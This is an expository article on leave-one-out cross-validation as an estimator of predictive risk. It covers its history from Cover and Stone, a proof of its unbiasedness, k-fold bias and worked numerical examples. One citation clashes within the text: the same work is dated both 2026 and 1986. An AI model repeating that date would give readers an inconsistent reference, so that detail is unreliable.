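# Leave-one-out error as an estimator of risk: from Cover and Stone to modern generalisation bounds

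## What is the leave-one-out error, and what is it supposed to tell us?

The leave-one-out error is an estimate of how often, or how badly, a trained predictor will go wrong on data it has not seen. To compute it, we remove one data point from the sample, train on the rest, and test the resulting predictor on the removed point. We repeat this for every point and average the losses. The method is a form of cross-validation, a family of techniques that test predictors on data kept out of their training, and statisticians have used versions of it since the 1960s. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2010) attribute the family's popularity to its generality. Splitting the data works for almost any learning method, whereas many rival estimates of error hold only for one kind of problem.

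### Data, loss and risk

A data point z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y. In the running example from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), x is the colour and softness of a papaya and y is whether it tastes good. A sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) holds n such points, which the theory assumes are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

A learning algorithm A takes a sample S and returns a predictor A(S), a function that assigns a label to every possible input. Most of the theory also requires the algorithm to be symmetric, meaning that its output does not depend on the order of the training points. A procedure that gives more weight to later points is not symmetric.

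The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a predictor f does on a point z = (x, y). Two losses cover nearly everything that follows:

- 0-1 loss, for classification: ℓ(f, z) = 0 if f(x) = y, and 1 otherwise.
- Squared loss, for numerical labels such as a baby's birth weight: ℓ(f, z) = (f(x) − y)².

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh data point z from the same distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)]

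Under 0-1 loss this is simply the probability of a mistake, or the long-run frequency of mistakes if the predictor stays in use. The risk of the trained predictor, R(A(S)), also goes by the name of test error. It depends on the luck of the sample, since another n points would have produced another predictor with another risk. Averaging over all samples of size n gives the expected risk at size n:

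Rₙ = E[R(A(S))]

This second quantity is a property of the algorithm, not of any one trained predictor. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) point out in *Cross-validation* that someone about to deploy a particular model cares mostly about R(A(S)), while a researcher comparing algorithms may care more about Rₙ. The two are easy to mix up, which causes much of the confusion about leave-one-out.

### Why the training error is too low

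Neither quantity is computable, because the distribution is unknown. The obvious substitute is the training error, the average loss of the predictor on its own training data:

TR(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)

Older papers call this the resubstitution estimate, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) calls it the apparent error rate. If a predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its average loss over n independent points is an unbiased estimate of its risk. But the algorithm chose A(S) using the same points on which it is now tested.

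The training error can be zero even when the risk is high, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule shows. This rule labels an input by copying the label of the closest training point. If the input is itself a training point, the closest point is that same point, so the rule copies the correct label. The training error is therefore zero whatever the risk, as long as no two training inputs coincide. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to the inputs, the risk would be 1/2 and the training error would still be zero. Devroye and Wagner (1979) note in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* that the training error had been discounted for rules of this kind for this reason.

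Nearest neighbours are an extreme case, but the optimism is there in milder form whenever an algorithm works by fitting its data. Take empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing, from a fixed class of predictors, one with the lowest training error. Let h* be the member of the class with the lowest risk. On every sample, the training error of the chosen predictor is at most that of h*, because it is the lowest in the class. Averaged over samples, the training error of h* equals R(h*), because h* does not depend on the data. And R(h*) is at most the risk of whatever predictor the algorithm chose. Putting these together:

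E[TR(S)] ≤ R(h*) ≤ Rₙ

So, on average, the training error of an empirical risk minimiser never overestimates its risk and usually underestimates it. For example, in ordinary least-squares regression with 100 data points, 20 input variables plus an intercept, a correct linear model and noise of variance σ², the expected training error is 0.79σ². The expected squared error on new labels at the same inputs is 1.21σ².

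The gap tends to grow with the richness of the class, and for classifiers the standard measure of richness is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers that cut a line at some threshold and call everything to the left positive have VC dimension 1. With two points, no threshold can make the right one positive and the left one negative. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. For an empirical risk minimiser over a class of VC dimension d, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a guarantee of this form, where C is a constant:

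R(A(S)) ≤ TR(S) + √(C(d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample

This is a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the risk or on its distance from an error computed on the sample. It is a high-probability bound, since it holds for all but a small fraction δ of samples. An in-expectation bound limits only the average over samples, which is a weaker guarantee for someone who has only one sample. An algorithm whose risk averages 0.01 may have a risk of 0.1 on one sample in ten.

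The training error is still useful for some algorithms. If a nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among k neighbours and k is large, a point's own label is only one vote of many, and Devroye and Wagner proved that the training error then becomes a reasonable estimate of the risk. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, found something similar for algorithms that penalise complicated predictors as well as training mistakes. But the user has to know which kind of algorithm they are using before trusting the training error.

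### Setting data aside

A cleaner remedy is to test on points that played no part in training. Let V be a set of m points that the user removes from S before training, and write S∖V for the rest. The hold-out estimate is

HO(S) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(A(S∖V), z), summing over the m points z in V

Given the training part, the predictor is fixed and the test points are independent of it, so standard statistical bounds apply. For losses between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that with probability at least 1 − δ the hold-out estimate lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) of the risk of A(S∖V). With m = 1,000 test points and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.043. It does not depend on the VC dimension or any other property of the algorithm.

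The m test points contribute nothing to the predictor. In a medical study of 60 patients, for example, setting aside 20 for testing leaves only 40 for training. Devroye and Wagner object that a statistician rarely has m additional observations, and one who did would add them to the training data.

Cross-validation gets round this by letting the points take turns. In k-fold cross-validation the user cuts S into k equal parts S₁, …, Sₖ, trains k times, each time without one part, and tests each predictor on the part it missed:

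CVₖ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ Σ ℓ(A(S∖Sⱼ), z), where j runs from 1 to k and z over the points of Sⱼ

Five and ten are common choices of k. Taking k = n, so that every part is a single point, gives the leave-one-out error. With S∖i for the sample without its i-th point,

LOO(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)

Older papers call the leave-one-out error the deleted estimate. Its formula is the same as that of the training error, except that S∖i replaces S. Computing it directly requires training the algorithm n times, which can be prohibitive for large models, as *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) notes. Many papers therefore study ways to approximate it from a single fit.

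### Five points on a line

In a small example, points at 0 and 1 have label A, and points at 2.5, 5 and 6 have label B. The algorithm is one-nearest-neighbour, so the training error is 0. To compute the leave-one-out error, we delete each point in turn and predict its label from the other four.

| Deleted point | True label | Nearest remaining point | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | A | 0 |
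| 1 | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2.5 | B | 1 | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | 6 | B | 0 |
| 6 | B | 5 | B | 0 |

The point at 2.5 is 1.5 from the nearest A and 2.5 from the nearest other B, so the rule wrongly labels it A when it is left out. This is the only mistake among the five points, so the leave-one-out error is 1/5.

A hold-out estimate on the same data would depend heavily on the split. Setting aside the points at 0 and 6 gives an estimate of 0, since the remaining three points classify both correctly. Setting aside the points at 2.5 and 6 gives 1/2. Leave-one-out tests every point once, so there is no split to choose and the same data always give the same estimate.

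The accuracy of the 1/5 estimate depends on the distribution. Suppose that inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 6 and that the true label changes from A to B at 2. The predictor trained on all five points switches halfway between 1 and 2.5, at 1.75. It errs only between 1.75 and 2, so its risk is 0.25/6, or about 0.04. The leave-one-out error is nearly five times as large. With five tests, it had to be a multiple of 1/5. The closest possible value to the risk was 0, but one error, on a point that happened to lie near the boundary, raised the estimate to 1/5.

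### What a user wants from it, and what stands in the way

The user wants to know R(A(S)), the risk of the predictor trained on all n points, without setting any of them aside for testing. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) makes this goal precise by comparing cross-validation with the ideal of training on all n points and then testing on n fresh ones. People also use cross-validation to choose between algorithms. For that, the estimates only need to rank the candidates correctly, so it does no harm if they are all off by the same amount.

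Leave-one-out tests on every point and trains on almost all of them, which is close to the ideal, but each predictor it tests is trained on only n − 1 points, and none is the predictor the user means to keep. Its error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected risk at size n − 1. The difference from the risk at size n is often negligible, but not always. In the five-point example, deleting the point at 2.5 moves the switch from 1.75 to 3 and raises the risk from about 0.04 to about 0.17. Averaged over the five deletions, the risk of the tested predictors is about 0.08, twice that of the predictor trained on all five points. More data usually helps a learning algorithm, so we would expect leave-one-out to slightly overestimate the risk at size n.

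The n tests also share almost all their training data. With 100 points, any two of the training sets have 98 of their 99 points in common, and each point tests one predictor and helps train the other 99. The n losses are therefore not independent, so the hold-out guarantee, which assumes independence, does not apply with m = n. An unusual sample can shift many of the losses in the same direction, and averaging them will not cancel that error.

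Both difficulties vanish when an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, a case that Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) consider in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*. Deleting a point changes nothing, so every loss is measured on the classifier the user will keep, and the n losses are independent. If the classifier has risk p, the expected squared distance between the leave-one-out error and the risk is p(1 − p)/n, the same as with n fresh test points. For an algorithm that learns from its data, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how its predictions change when one point is removed.

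## Where did it come from, and what did Cover and Stone contribute?

Statisticians and engineers came to the leave-one-out error separately in the 1960s and didn't share a vocabulary until the 1980s. Neither Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, nor Mervyn Stone, a statistician at University College London, was the first to delete one point and test on it, though papers in learning theory often credit one or the other with the method. Cover proposed it as a way to choose between classifiers. Stone turned it into a general method for choosing a predictor and then assessing the choice, which takes a second round of deletions inside the first.

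### From split samples to single deletions

Most of the following account of the statistical side comes from Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974), which opens with a history of the idea. In 1931, S. C. Larson randomly divided the sample of an educational study, fitted a regression on one part and tested it on the other. The correlation between predictions and outcomes shrank on the second part. Larson's inferences from this shrinkage, which Stone calls "reckless", prompted Robert Wherry to derive the adjusted correlation coefficient that regression software still reports. Ten years later, Paul Horst tried to predict success in marriage and found a similar drop between an original sample and a check sample. The size of the drop depended strongly on how he had built the predictor. By 1951 the practice had a name, and four psychologists contributed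 to a symposium on "the need and means of cross-validation".

All of this was hold-out testing. The idea of leaving out one item at a time came from work on discriminant analysis, which sorts items into known groups by their measurements. In 1963, while trying to settle who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace made a suggestion that, as far as Stone could tell, Peter Lachenbruch then developed into leave-one-out. M. Hills studied the error rates of discriminant rules in 1966, and D. F. Kerridge contributed in the discussion of Hills's paper. Lachenbruch and M. R. Mickey's 1968 paper gave the detailed treatment, and Efron (1983) later cited it for the method. William Cochran saw merit in the method because it works in problems too hard to solve by theory and because people with little statistical training can follow the reasoning.

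Stone credits Mosteller and John Tukey with the first clear general statement of the method, in a 1968 handbook chapter on data analysis for social psychologists. They called the procedure "simple cross-validation" and wrote that repeating it for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". Because refitting for every case takes a lot of computation, they advised fitting once to all the data where possible, then working out with little extra computation how much each deletion would change the fit.

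Leave-one-out cross-validation was easy to confuse with the jackknife, an older technique that also leaves out items one at a time. The jackknife uses the deletions to compute "pseudovalues" that correct the bias of an estimate, while cross-validation uses each deleted item as a test. Mosteller and Tukey added to the confusion by using both in the same chapter. Seymour Geisser, who arrived at Stone's method independently, once described it as being of "predictive jack-knife type".

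### The same idea in pattern recognition

Engineers working on machine recognition of characters and signals faced the same problem but had a mostly separate literature. A. Luntz (often spelled Lunts) and V. Brailovsky published their analysis in a Russian cybernetics journal. It is usually cited as Luntz and Brailovsky (1969), *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition*, but Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, date it to 1967 and note that some researchers regard it as the earliest theoretical analysis of a leave-one-out argument.

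Luntz and Brailovsky already knew the method's main weakness, which is that it gives sharp results about the average over samples but not necessarily about the sample at hand. They connected its variance with how sensitive the learning algorithm is to small changes in the training data, and gave an example in which the risk can vary widely although the leave-one-out error is small. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis followed this up in a 1974 book by asking whether, for most classification algorithms of practical interest, a small leave-one-out error does imply a small risk with high probability. The complaint about variance persisted. In *In Search of the Infamous Error Rate*, a comic poem about error estimation, Toussaint grants that leave-one-out is unbiased but adds, "But the variance! Oh no! It's deficient."

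Cover's contribution is the chapter "Learning in pattern recognition" in *Methodologies of Pattern Recognition* (1969), the proceedings of a January 1968 conference in Honolulu, edited by Satosi Watanabe. Devroye (1988) gives the clearest short account of the proposal, in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*. Cover suggested leaving out each of n + 1 labelled points in turn and counting the errors on the deleted points. Devroye discusses this as a way to select a rule from a collection. If we choose the number of neighbours k in a nearest-neighbour rule by training error, k = 1 always wins or ties because its training error is zero.

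For example, suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2.1, 3 and 4, all labelled A except 2.1, which is labelled B. The training error is 0 with k = 1 and 1/5 with k = 3, since the two A's on either side of the B outvote it, so the training error favours k = 1. When each point is deleted in turn and predicted from the rest, the rule with k = 1 gets two points wrong, the B and the A at 3, whose nearest remaining neighbour is the B. With k = 3 it gets only the B wrong. The leave-one-out error is therefore 2/5 for k = 1 and 1/5 for k = 3, so Cover's count favours k = 3, which does not let one odd label decide the predictions around it.

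Devroye could prove little about Cover's way of choosing a rule from a large collection, so he recommended a separate test set instead, for which good guarantees were available. He thought cross-validation would probably do as well or better, but had "not been able to show this thus far".

In the mid-1960s, Cover and Peter Hart proved that the nearest-neighbour rule, given enough data, errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. According to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), this work strongly influenced Terry Wagner, who taught in Austin and later drew Devroye into the subject as a doctoral student. Wagner's *Deleted Estimates of the Bayes Risk* (1973) called the leave-one-out error the "deleted estimate", a name engineers used for years. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any classifier could have for a given distribution,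 and Wagner showed that under mild assumptions the deleted estimate converges to it as the sample grows. The Bayes risk differs from the risk of the trained rule, and the estimate can converge to it only if the rule's own risk does too. Wagner later worked with W. H. Rogers, and then with Devroye, to prove the first bounds on the distance between the deleted estimate and the risk of the trained rule that hold for every distribution.

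### Stone's step: choose, then assess the choice

Stone read the 1974 paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. It does not cite Cover, Luntz and Brailovsky, or Wagner. In the earlier work that Stone knew, Hills, Kerridge, Lachenbruch and Mickey had all assessed a rule whose form was already fixed, but Stone also wanted to use the data to choose the form.

Stone starts with what he calls a prescription, a family of predictors with a setting α left open. In the notation used so far, A(S; α) is the predictor that the algorithm returns from the sample S when the setting is α. The setting might be the number of neighbours, a choice of input variables or how much to flatten a regression line. Stone insisted that a prescription is not a statistical model. It "is neither true nor false" and can only succeed or fail at predicting.

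One of Stone's simplest prescriptions uses no input variables. Given a sample of numbers, it predicts that the next number will be α times the sample mean, so an α below 1 pulls the prediction towards zero. With squared loss and the sample 1, 2, 3, the steps are as follows.

| Stone's term | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Take the α with the lowest training error | α = 1 |
| Naive assessment of the naive choice | Report that training error | 0.67 |
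| Cross-validatory assessment of the naive choice | Delete each point, make the naive choice on the rest, test on the deleted point | 1.50 |
| Cross-validatory choice | Take the α with the lowest leave-one-out error | α = 0.88, with leave-one-out error 1.44 |
| Cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice | Delete each point, make the cross-validatory choice on the rest, test on the deleted point | 1.86 |

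In the first three rows, the training error is too low and the leave-one-out error corrects it, which would not have surprised Lachenbruch or Mosteller. Stone remarks here that the corrected figure is "strictly relevant" to samples of size n − 1, not n, and considers the gain in realism well worth this conservatism.

Cross-validatory choice goes further, and uses the leave-one-out error to pick the setting. Stone's criterion is

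C(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i; α), zᵢ)

and the choice, α†(S), is the value of α that makes it smallest. For our three numbers the means of the remaining two are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the best multiplier for predicting 1, 2 and 3 from them is 0.88.

The score of 1.44 is too low as an estimate of the chosen predictor's error, for the same reason that the training error of an empirical risk minimiser is too low. The user searched for the α with the lowest score on these n tests, so all n deleted points helped to select 0.88 and none of them is still a fresh test of it.

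Stone's remedy is to treat the choice of α as part of the training and to delete a point before making it. For each i, the procedure sets aside zᵢ and runs a complete leave-one-out search on the other n − 1 points, which means deleting a second point j. It then trains with the setting it found and tests on zᵢ:

C† = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i; α†(S∖i)), zᵢ)

In the example, deleting the 3 leaves 1 and 2. Leave-one-out on those two points predicts the 1 as 2α and the 2 as α, and the squared loss is smallest at α = 0.8. The prediction for the deleted point is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, a squared loss of 3.24. Deleting the 2 gives a loss of 0.64, and deleting the 1 gives 1.71. The average is 1.86, compared with the 1.44 found by the search. It is also higher than the plain mean's 1.50, so trying to improve on the mean does not seem to have helped on this tiny sample.

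Stone calls this a "two-deep" analysis and cites a page of Mosteller and Tukey for comparison, so the nesting was not wholly new either. It is now usually called nested cross-validation. Done directly, it takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to be trained once for each setting and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points that can be deleted.

The paper's main application used data from 27 satellites, whose orbits Desmond King-Hele and G. E. Cook had used to estimate the shape of the Earth's gravitational field. They wrote the field as a series of terms and had to decide how many to fit. After what Stone calls "some delicate comparisons", they settled on eight. Stone's criterion, applied to every length from one term to sixteen, was also lowest at eight, at 1.17. The nested assessment was 1.63, about 40% higher, and Stone treats the difference as the correction needed for having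 searched for the best length. Computing the nested assessment by brute force would have taken 5,616 fits (351 pairs of satellites times 16 lengths), but Stone had formulas for least squares that avoid refitting. The best length was still eight terms when any one satellite was left out, except for two satellites whose removal led to nine.

King-Hele and Cook's own choice could not be assessed in the same way, because they had made it by judgement rather than by a fixed rule. Stone writes that one would have to turn them into "a memoryless machine" and feed it 27 data sets, each with one satellite missing. The same problem arises whenever someone looks at all the data, settles on a model and only then cross-validates it, because leaving out observations at that stage does not test the judgement used to choose the model.

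Stone acknowledged that the belief that choosing in this way improves predictions "can at present only be supported by numerical examples". One example used baseball batting averages. Stone's method mixed each player's own average with the average of all the players, and its squared errors for the rest of the season summed to 0.0121, against 0.0146 for a well-known competitor, the James–Stein estimator as adapted by Dennis Lindley. But R. L. Plackett had sceptically suggested predicting the overall average for everyone, which gave a total of 0.0120. Stone's criterion rightly gave the individual records little weight, putting 88% on the overall average, but the example hardly proves that his method was needed.

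The statisticians at the meeting were divided. G. A. Barnard called sample splitting one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics, but thought that cross-validation had "a shaky fundament" and should be a last resort. F. Downton could not see where acceptable prescriptions would come from. A. P. Dawid made the most useful contribution for later theory. He asked how reliable the assessment itself is, and admitted to "a worrying feeling" that the estimates might not settle down however large the sample became. Luntz and Brailovsky had made much the same complaint in Russian a few years earlier, but apparently no one at the meeting knew of it. Stone replied that the method would "undoubtedly benefit from some theoretical underpinning".

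### Who deserves the credit

Others proposed choosing by deletion before Stone or at about the same time. In 1971 David Allen proposed selecting regression variables by the prediction sum of squares, or PRESS, which is the sum of squared errors on the deleted points. R. R. Hocking pointed out in the discussion that Stone's criterion for choosing variables is exactly PRESS divided by n. Cover's suggestion about classifiers predates Allen's proposal. Geisser reached the same method as Stone at about the same time. He called it "predictive sample reuse", but also allowed several points to be left out at once. Stone thought leaving out several was the wrong approach and guessed that any optimality theorems in the area would require leaving out exactly one.

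Stone did not invent leave-one-out. The introduction to his paper quotes a definition that Mosteller and Tukey had given six years earlier. Mario Cortina Borja's otherwise useful tribute for the UCL Department of Statistical Science, *A little more than half a century ago* (2024), is therefore mistaken when it says of Stone's paper that leave-one-out "is firstly defined there". Stone contributed a general framework that covers any loss and any family of predictors, and that keeps choosing a setting separate from assessing the choice. Cover's contribution was narrower, but it led directly to learning theory, through Wagner and then Devroye.

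This probably explains why learning theorists cite Cover and Stone but seldom mention Hills or Lachenbruch. Stone's general definition and Cover's count of errors are more useful for proving results about an arbitrary algorithm than a paper on the error rates of discriminant functions. By the late 1980s the two literatures had largely merged. The 1986 *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* treat "cross validation" and "leave-one-out" as two names for one method, and Devroye credits the method both to Lunts and Brailovsky and to Stone.

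The same paper by Devroye also cites a different Stone. Charles J. Stone proved in 1977 that the risk of a k-nearest-neighbour rule approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution of the data, provided that k grows with the sample size n, but more slowly. This was the first proof that a rule has this property, called universal consistency, and it does not involve deleting points. Mervyn Stone also published a much-cited paper in 1977, *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-validation and Akaike's Criterion*, which connects leave-one-out with a standard formula for choosing between models. A reference to "Stone (1977)" therefore means Charles if the subject is the consistency of nearest neighbours, and almost certainly Mervyn if it is cross-validation.

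## Which quantity does it estimate without bias?

The leave-one-out error on n points is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk at size n − 1. If the n points are independent draws from the same distribution, then

E[LOO(S)] = Rₙ₋₁

Unbiasedness is a property of the average over samples, so any single estimate may still be far off. The proof is short, and each step requires a different assumption about the data.

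### The proof

The first step moves the expectation inside the sum:

E[LOO(S)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)]

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other. The heavy overlap between the training sets therefore does not affect the expected leave-one-out error, though it complicates almost everything else about the method.

The second step takes a single i and holds the other n − 1 points fixed. A(S∖i) is then a fixed predictor and zᵢ is a fresh point that had no influence on it, so its expected loss is by definition the risk:

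E[ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ) | S∖i] = R(A(S∖i))

This step needs independence. Suppose someone accidentally enters every record in a data set twice. When we delete a point, its duplicate remains, and the one-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the duplicate's label, so the leave-one-out error is zero whatever the risk. A medical data set with several scans of each patient can cause a milder version of the same problem.

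The third step averages over the n − 1 remaining points. They are themselves a sample of size n − 1 from the distribution, so

E[R(A(S∖i))] = Rₙ₋₁

All n terms therefore have the same expectation, Rₙ₋₁, and so does their average. This step requires the points to be identically distributed, as did the second step, where we treated zᵢ as a typical fresh point. If the distribution drifted during data collection, the terms would have different expectations, and their average would measure performance on a mixture of old and new conditions, which may not be much use for predicting the next point.

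The proof does not depend on the quality of the algorithm or on the VC dimension, and the loss only needs to have a finite expectation. The algorithm need not be symmetric, because deleting a point leaves n − 1 independent draws in their original order. The identity therefore holds for nearest neighbours, a neural network stopped halfway through training, and a rule that always predicts the rarer label.

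The "algorithm" can also be a whole procedure that includes a search for the best setting, so Stone's nested assessment estimates without bias the expected risk of that procedure when trained on n − 1 examples. The identity does not apply to the lowest score found during the search, because that score is not the leave-one-out error of any procedure fixed in advance.

The same argument works for k-fold cross-validation, as Lei (2025) notes in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*. Each predictor trains on n − n/k points, so the k-fold estimate is unbiased for the expected risk at that sample size. Measures that compare pairs of points, such as the AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one), require a different way of deleting points. For the AUC, O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation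 Variance*, use leave-pair-out, which deletes one positive and one negative case at a time.

### The sample mean

We can check the identity by hand in Stone's simplest example. The data are numbers y₁, …, yₙ with no inputs, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The algorithm uses the sample mean ȳ to predict the next number, and the loss is squared error.

Deleting yᵢ changes the mean to (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1). The error on the deleted point is therefore

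yᵢ − (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1) = (n/(n − 1)) (yᵢ − ȳ)

So each leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual multiplied by n/(n − 1). Squaring and averaging gives

LOO(S) = (n/(n − 1)) s², where s² = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²/(n − 1)

Here s² is the usual sample variance, whose expectation is σ², so the leave-one-out error has expectation σ²n/(n − 1), or σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)).

The mean of m points, used to predict a fresh point, has expected risk σ²(1 + 1/m). The fresh point varies around μ, which contributes σ², and the mean varies around μ, which contributes σ²/m. Setting m = n − 1 gives the expectation of the leave-one-out error.

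For the data 1, 2, 4, 5, the mean is 3 and the training error is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

| Deleted point | Mean of the other three | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | 7.11 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 7.11 |

The average of the last column is 4.44. The formula gives the same answer, since s² = 10/3 and 4/3 × 10/3 = 4.44. The leave-one-out error is much higher than the training error because each point no longer pulls the mean towards itself before we test on it.

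### Three targets

A user might want to estimate the risk of the predictor in hand, the expected risk at sample size n, or the expected risk at sample size n − 1. To calculate these, suppose the four values came from a normal distribution with mean 3.5 and variance 3.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | TR(S) | 2.50 |
| Risk of the predictor in hand, R(A(S)) | σ² + (ȳ − μ)² | 3.25 |
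| Expected risk at size 4 | σ²(1 + 1/4) | 3.75 |
| Expected risk at size 3 | σ²(1 + 1/3) | 4.00 |
| Leave-one-out error | LOO(S) | 4.44 |

The identity applies only to the expected risk at size 3. The leave-one-out error differs even from that by 0.44, because this sample is more spread out than usual.

The two expected risks differ systematically, by 0.25, and we can study this gap by asking how fast the algorithm improves with more data. The difference between the expected risk at size 4 and the risk of the predictor trained on this sample is due to chance. This sample's mean was fairly close to 3.5, so its predictor is better than average.

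### The learning curve and the bias of k-fold

The learning curve plots the expected risk Rₙ against n. As an estimate of Rₙ, the leave-one-out error has bias Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ, which is the drop in the curve from n − 1 to n. For the sample mean, this bias is σ²/(n(n − 1)), or 0.25 in the example and 0.0003 with 100 points from the same distribution.

In many problems the curve looks roughly like a + b/n. For least-squares regression with D coefficients, Arlot and Celisse give b ≈ σ²D. On such a curve, the biases are

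- leave-one-out: b/(n(n − 1))
- k-fold: b/(n(k − 1))

With 100 points, the bias of ten-fold cross-validation is therefore 11 times that of leave-one-out. Whether this matters depends on b. For least squares with p normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, Bates and colleagues give the exact curve, Rₙ = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With p = 20, the biases in units of σ² are:

| Method | Bias with 100 points | Bias with 30 points |
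|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Ten-fold | 0.037 | 1.11 |
| Five-fold | 0.086 | 4.44 |
| Two-fold | 0.436 | cannot fit 20 coefficients to 15 points |

The expected risk itself is 1.25σ² with 100 points and 3.22σ² with 30. Five-fold cross-validation on 30 points therefore more than doubles the figure it is meant to estimate, because 24 points are barely enough to fit 20 coefficients. If n and p grow together with n = 5p, the ten-fold bias never goes away but settles at about 0.036σ², whereas the leave-one-out bias shrinks like 1/n. (Bates and colleagues write at one point that the cross-validation estimate is typically smaller than the expected risk at size n. This must be a slip, since fewer training points usually mean a higher risk, and their own appendix describes the bias as upward.)

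The learning curve need not fall smoothly, or at all. Lei mentions an artificial rule that returns the sample mean when n is even and the sample mean plus 1 when n is odd. Under squared loss, the extra 1 adds 1 to the expected risk at every odd size. Leave-one-out is still unbiased for Rₙ₋₁, but on average it overestimates Rₙ by slightly more than 1 when n is even and underestimates it by nearly 1 when n is odd. Collecting more data does not remove this bias.

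One way to exclude such rules is to assume uniform stability, which means that deleting any training point from any sample changes the loss at every point by at most some small β. For many standard algorithms β is at most C/n for a constant C. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, asked whether this is enough to make k-fold cross-validation accurate. Removing a whole fold means removing n/k points one after another, and the changes add up to at most

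C/n + C/(n − 1) + … + C/(n − n/k + 1) ≤ C log(k/(k − 1))

The limit is 0.105C for ten folds and 0.223C for five, whatever the sample size. For leave-one-out, k = n and the sum has a single term, C/n.

An upper limit that doesn't shrink might only reflect a crude proof, so Aghbalou and colleagues also constructed cases in which the error really is this large. The first is a regression problem with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty weakens as n grows, in such a way that β ≤ 2/n and the loss keeps falling by small steps. If the loss is at most M and n is at most e^M, the expected distance between the k-fold estimate and the risk of the predictor in hand is at least

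2 log(k/(k − 1)) (1 − 1/M)

With ten folds, 1,000 points and M = 7, this is about 0.18. A second construction, for stochastic gradient descent (the step-by-step method used to train neural networks), has a lower bound of (1/3) log(k/(k − 1)), or about 0.035 for ten folds.

These bounds are less alarming than they look, because an error of 0.18 is small for a loss that can reach 7, and M has to grow with the logarithm of n. On any one problem with a bounded loss, the risk cannot keep falling by steps of about 2/n forever, because those steps would add up to infinity. Aghbalou and colleagues have shown that no single error bound that shrinks to zero can cover every algorithm with this degree of stability, but they accept that they have not shown k-fold to fail on a fixed problem as n grows.

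Aghbalou and colleagues recommend a correction that Prabir Burman proposed in 1989. It adds the training error of the full predictor to the k-fold estimate and subtracts the average loss, over the whole sample, of the k predictors trained with one fold withheld. The difference between these two terms estimates how much the full predictor gained from the withheld points. For the sample mean, the correction removes the bias exactly for any number of folds. On the sample 1, 2, 4, 5, it lowers the leave-one-out error from 4.44 to 4.17, which is s²(1 + 1/4), the standard unbiased estimate of the expected risk at size 4. For uniformly stable algorithms with β ≤ C/n, they prove that the correction reduces the bias part of the error to at most 6C/n.

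They also tried the correction on eight public data sets, using it to choose the penalty for support vector machines, a family of penalised predictors. With three, four or five folds, the predictor chosen with the corrected estimate always had a lower test error than the one chosen with plain k-fold. For predicting the strength of concrete with three folds, the mean squared error fell from 146.9 to 126.5. On several classification data sets the gain was tiny compared with the reported standard deviations. The correction changed the choices, so the bias must have differed between candidates. Losing a fifth of the data usually raises the error of a weakly penalised predictor more than that of a heavily penalised one, so k-fold tends to select too large a penalty.

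### The predictor in hand

The bias of leave-one-out is usually small, but this doesn't mean that it estimates the risk of the predictor in hand as well as it estimates the average risk. Statisticians had noticed since at least the 1990s that cross-validation tracks the risk in hand only weakly, and Bates and colleagues proved a strong version of this for linear regression.

Their result is easiest to see with the sample mean, which is a linear regression with only an intercept. The samples 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3, 4, 6, 7 have the same spread, so both have a leave-one-out error of 4.44. But if the true mean is 3.5 and the variance is 3, the first predictor has a risk of 3.25 and the second a risk of 5.25. The leave-one-out error depends only on the sample variance, while the sample affects the predictor's risk only through its mean. These are independent for normal data, so a low leave-one-out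 error is no evidence that our predictor has a relatively low risk.

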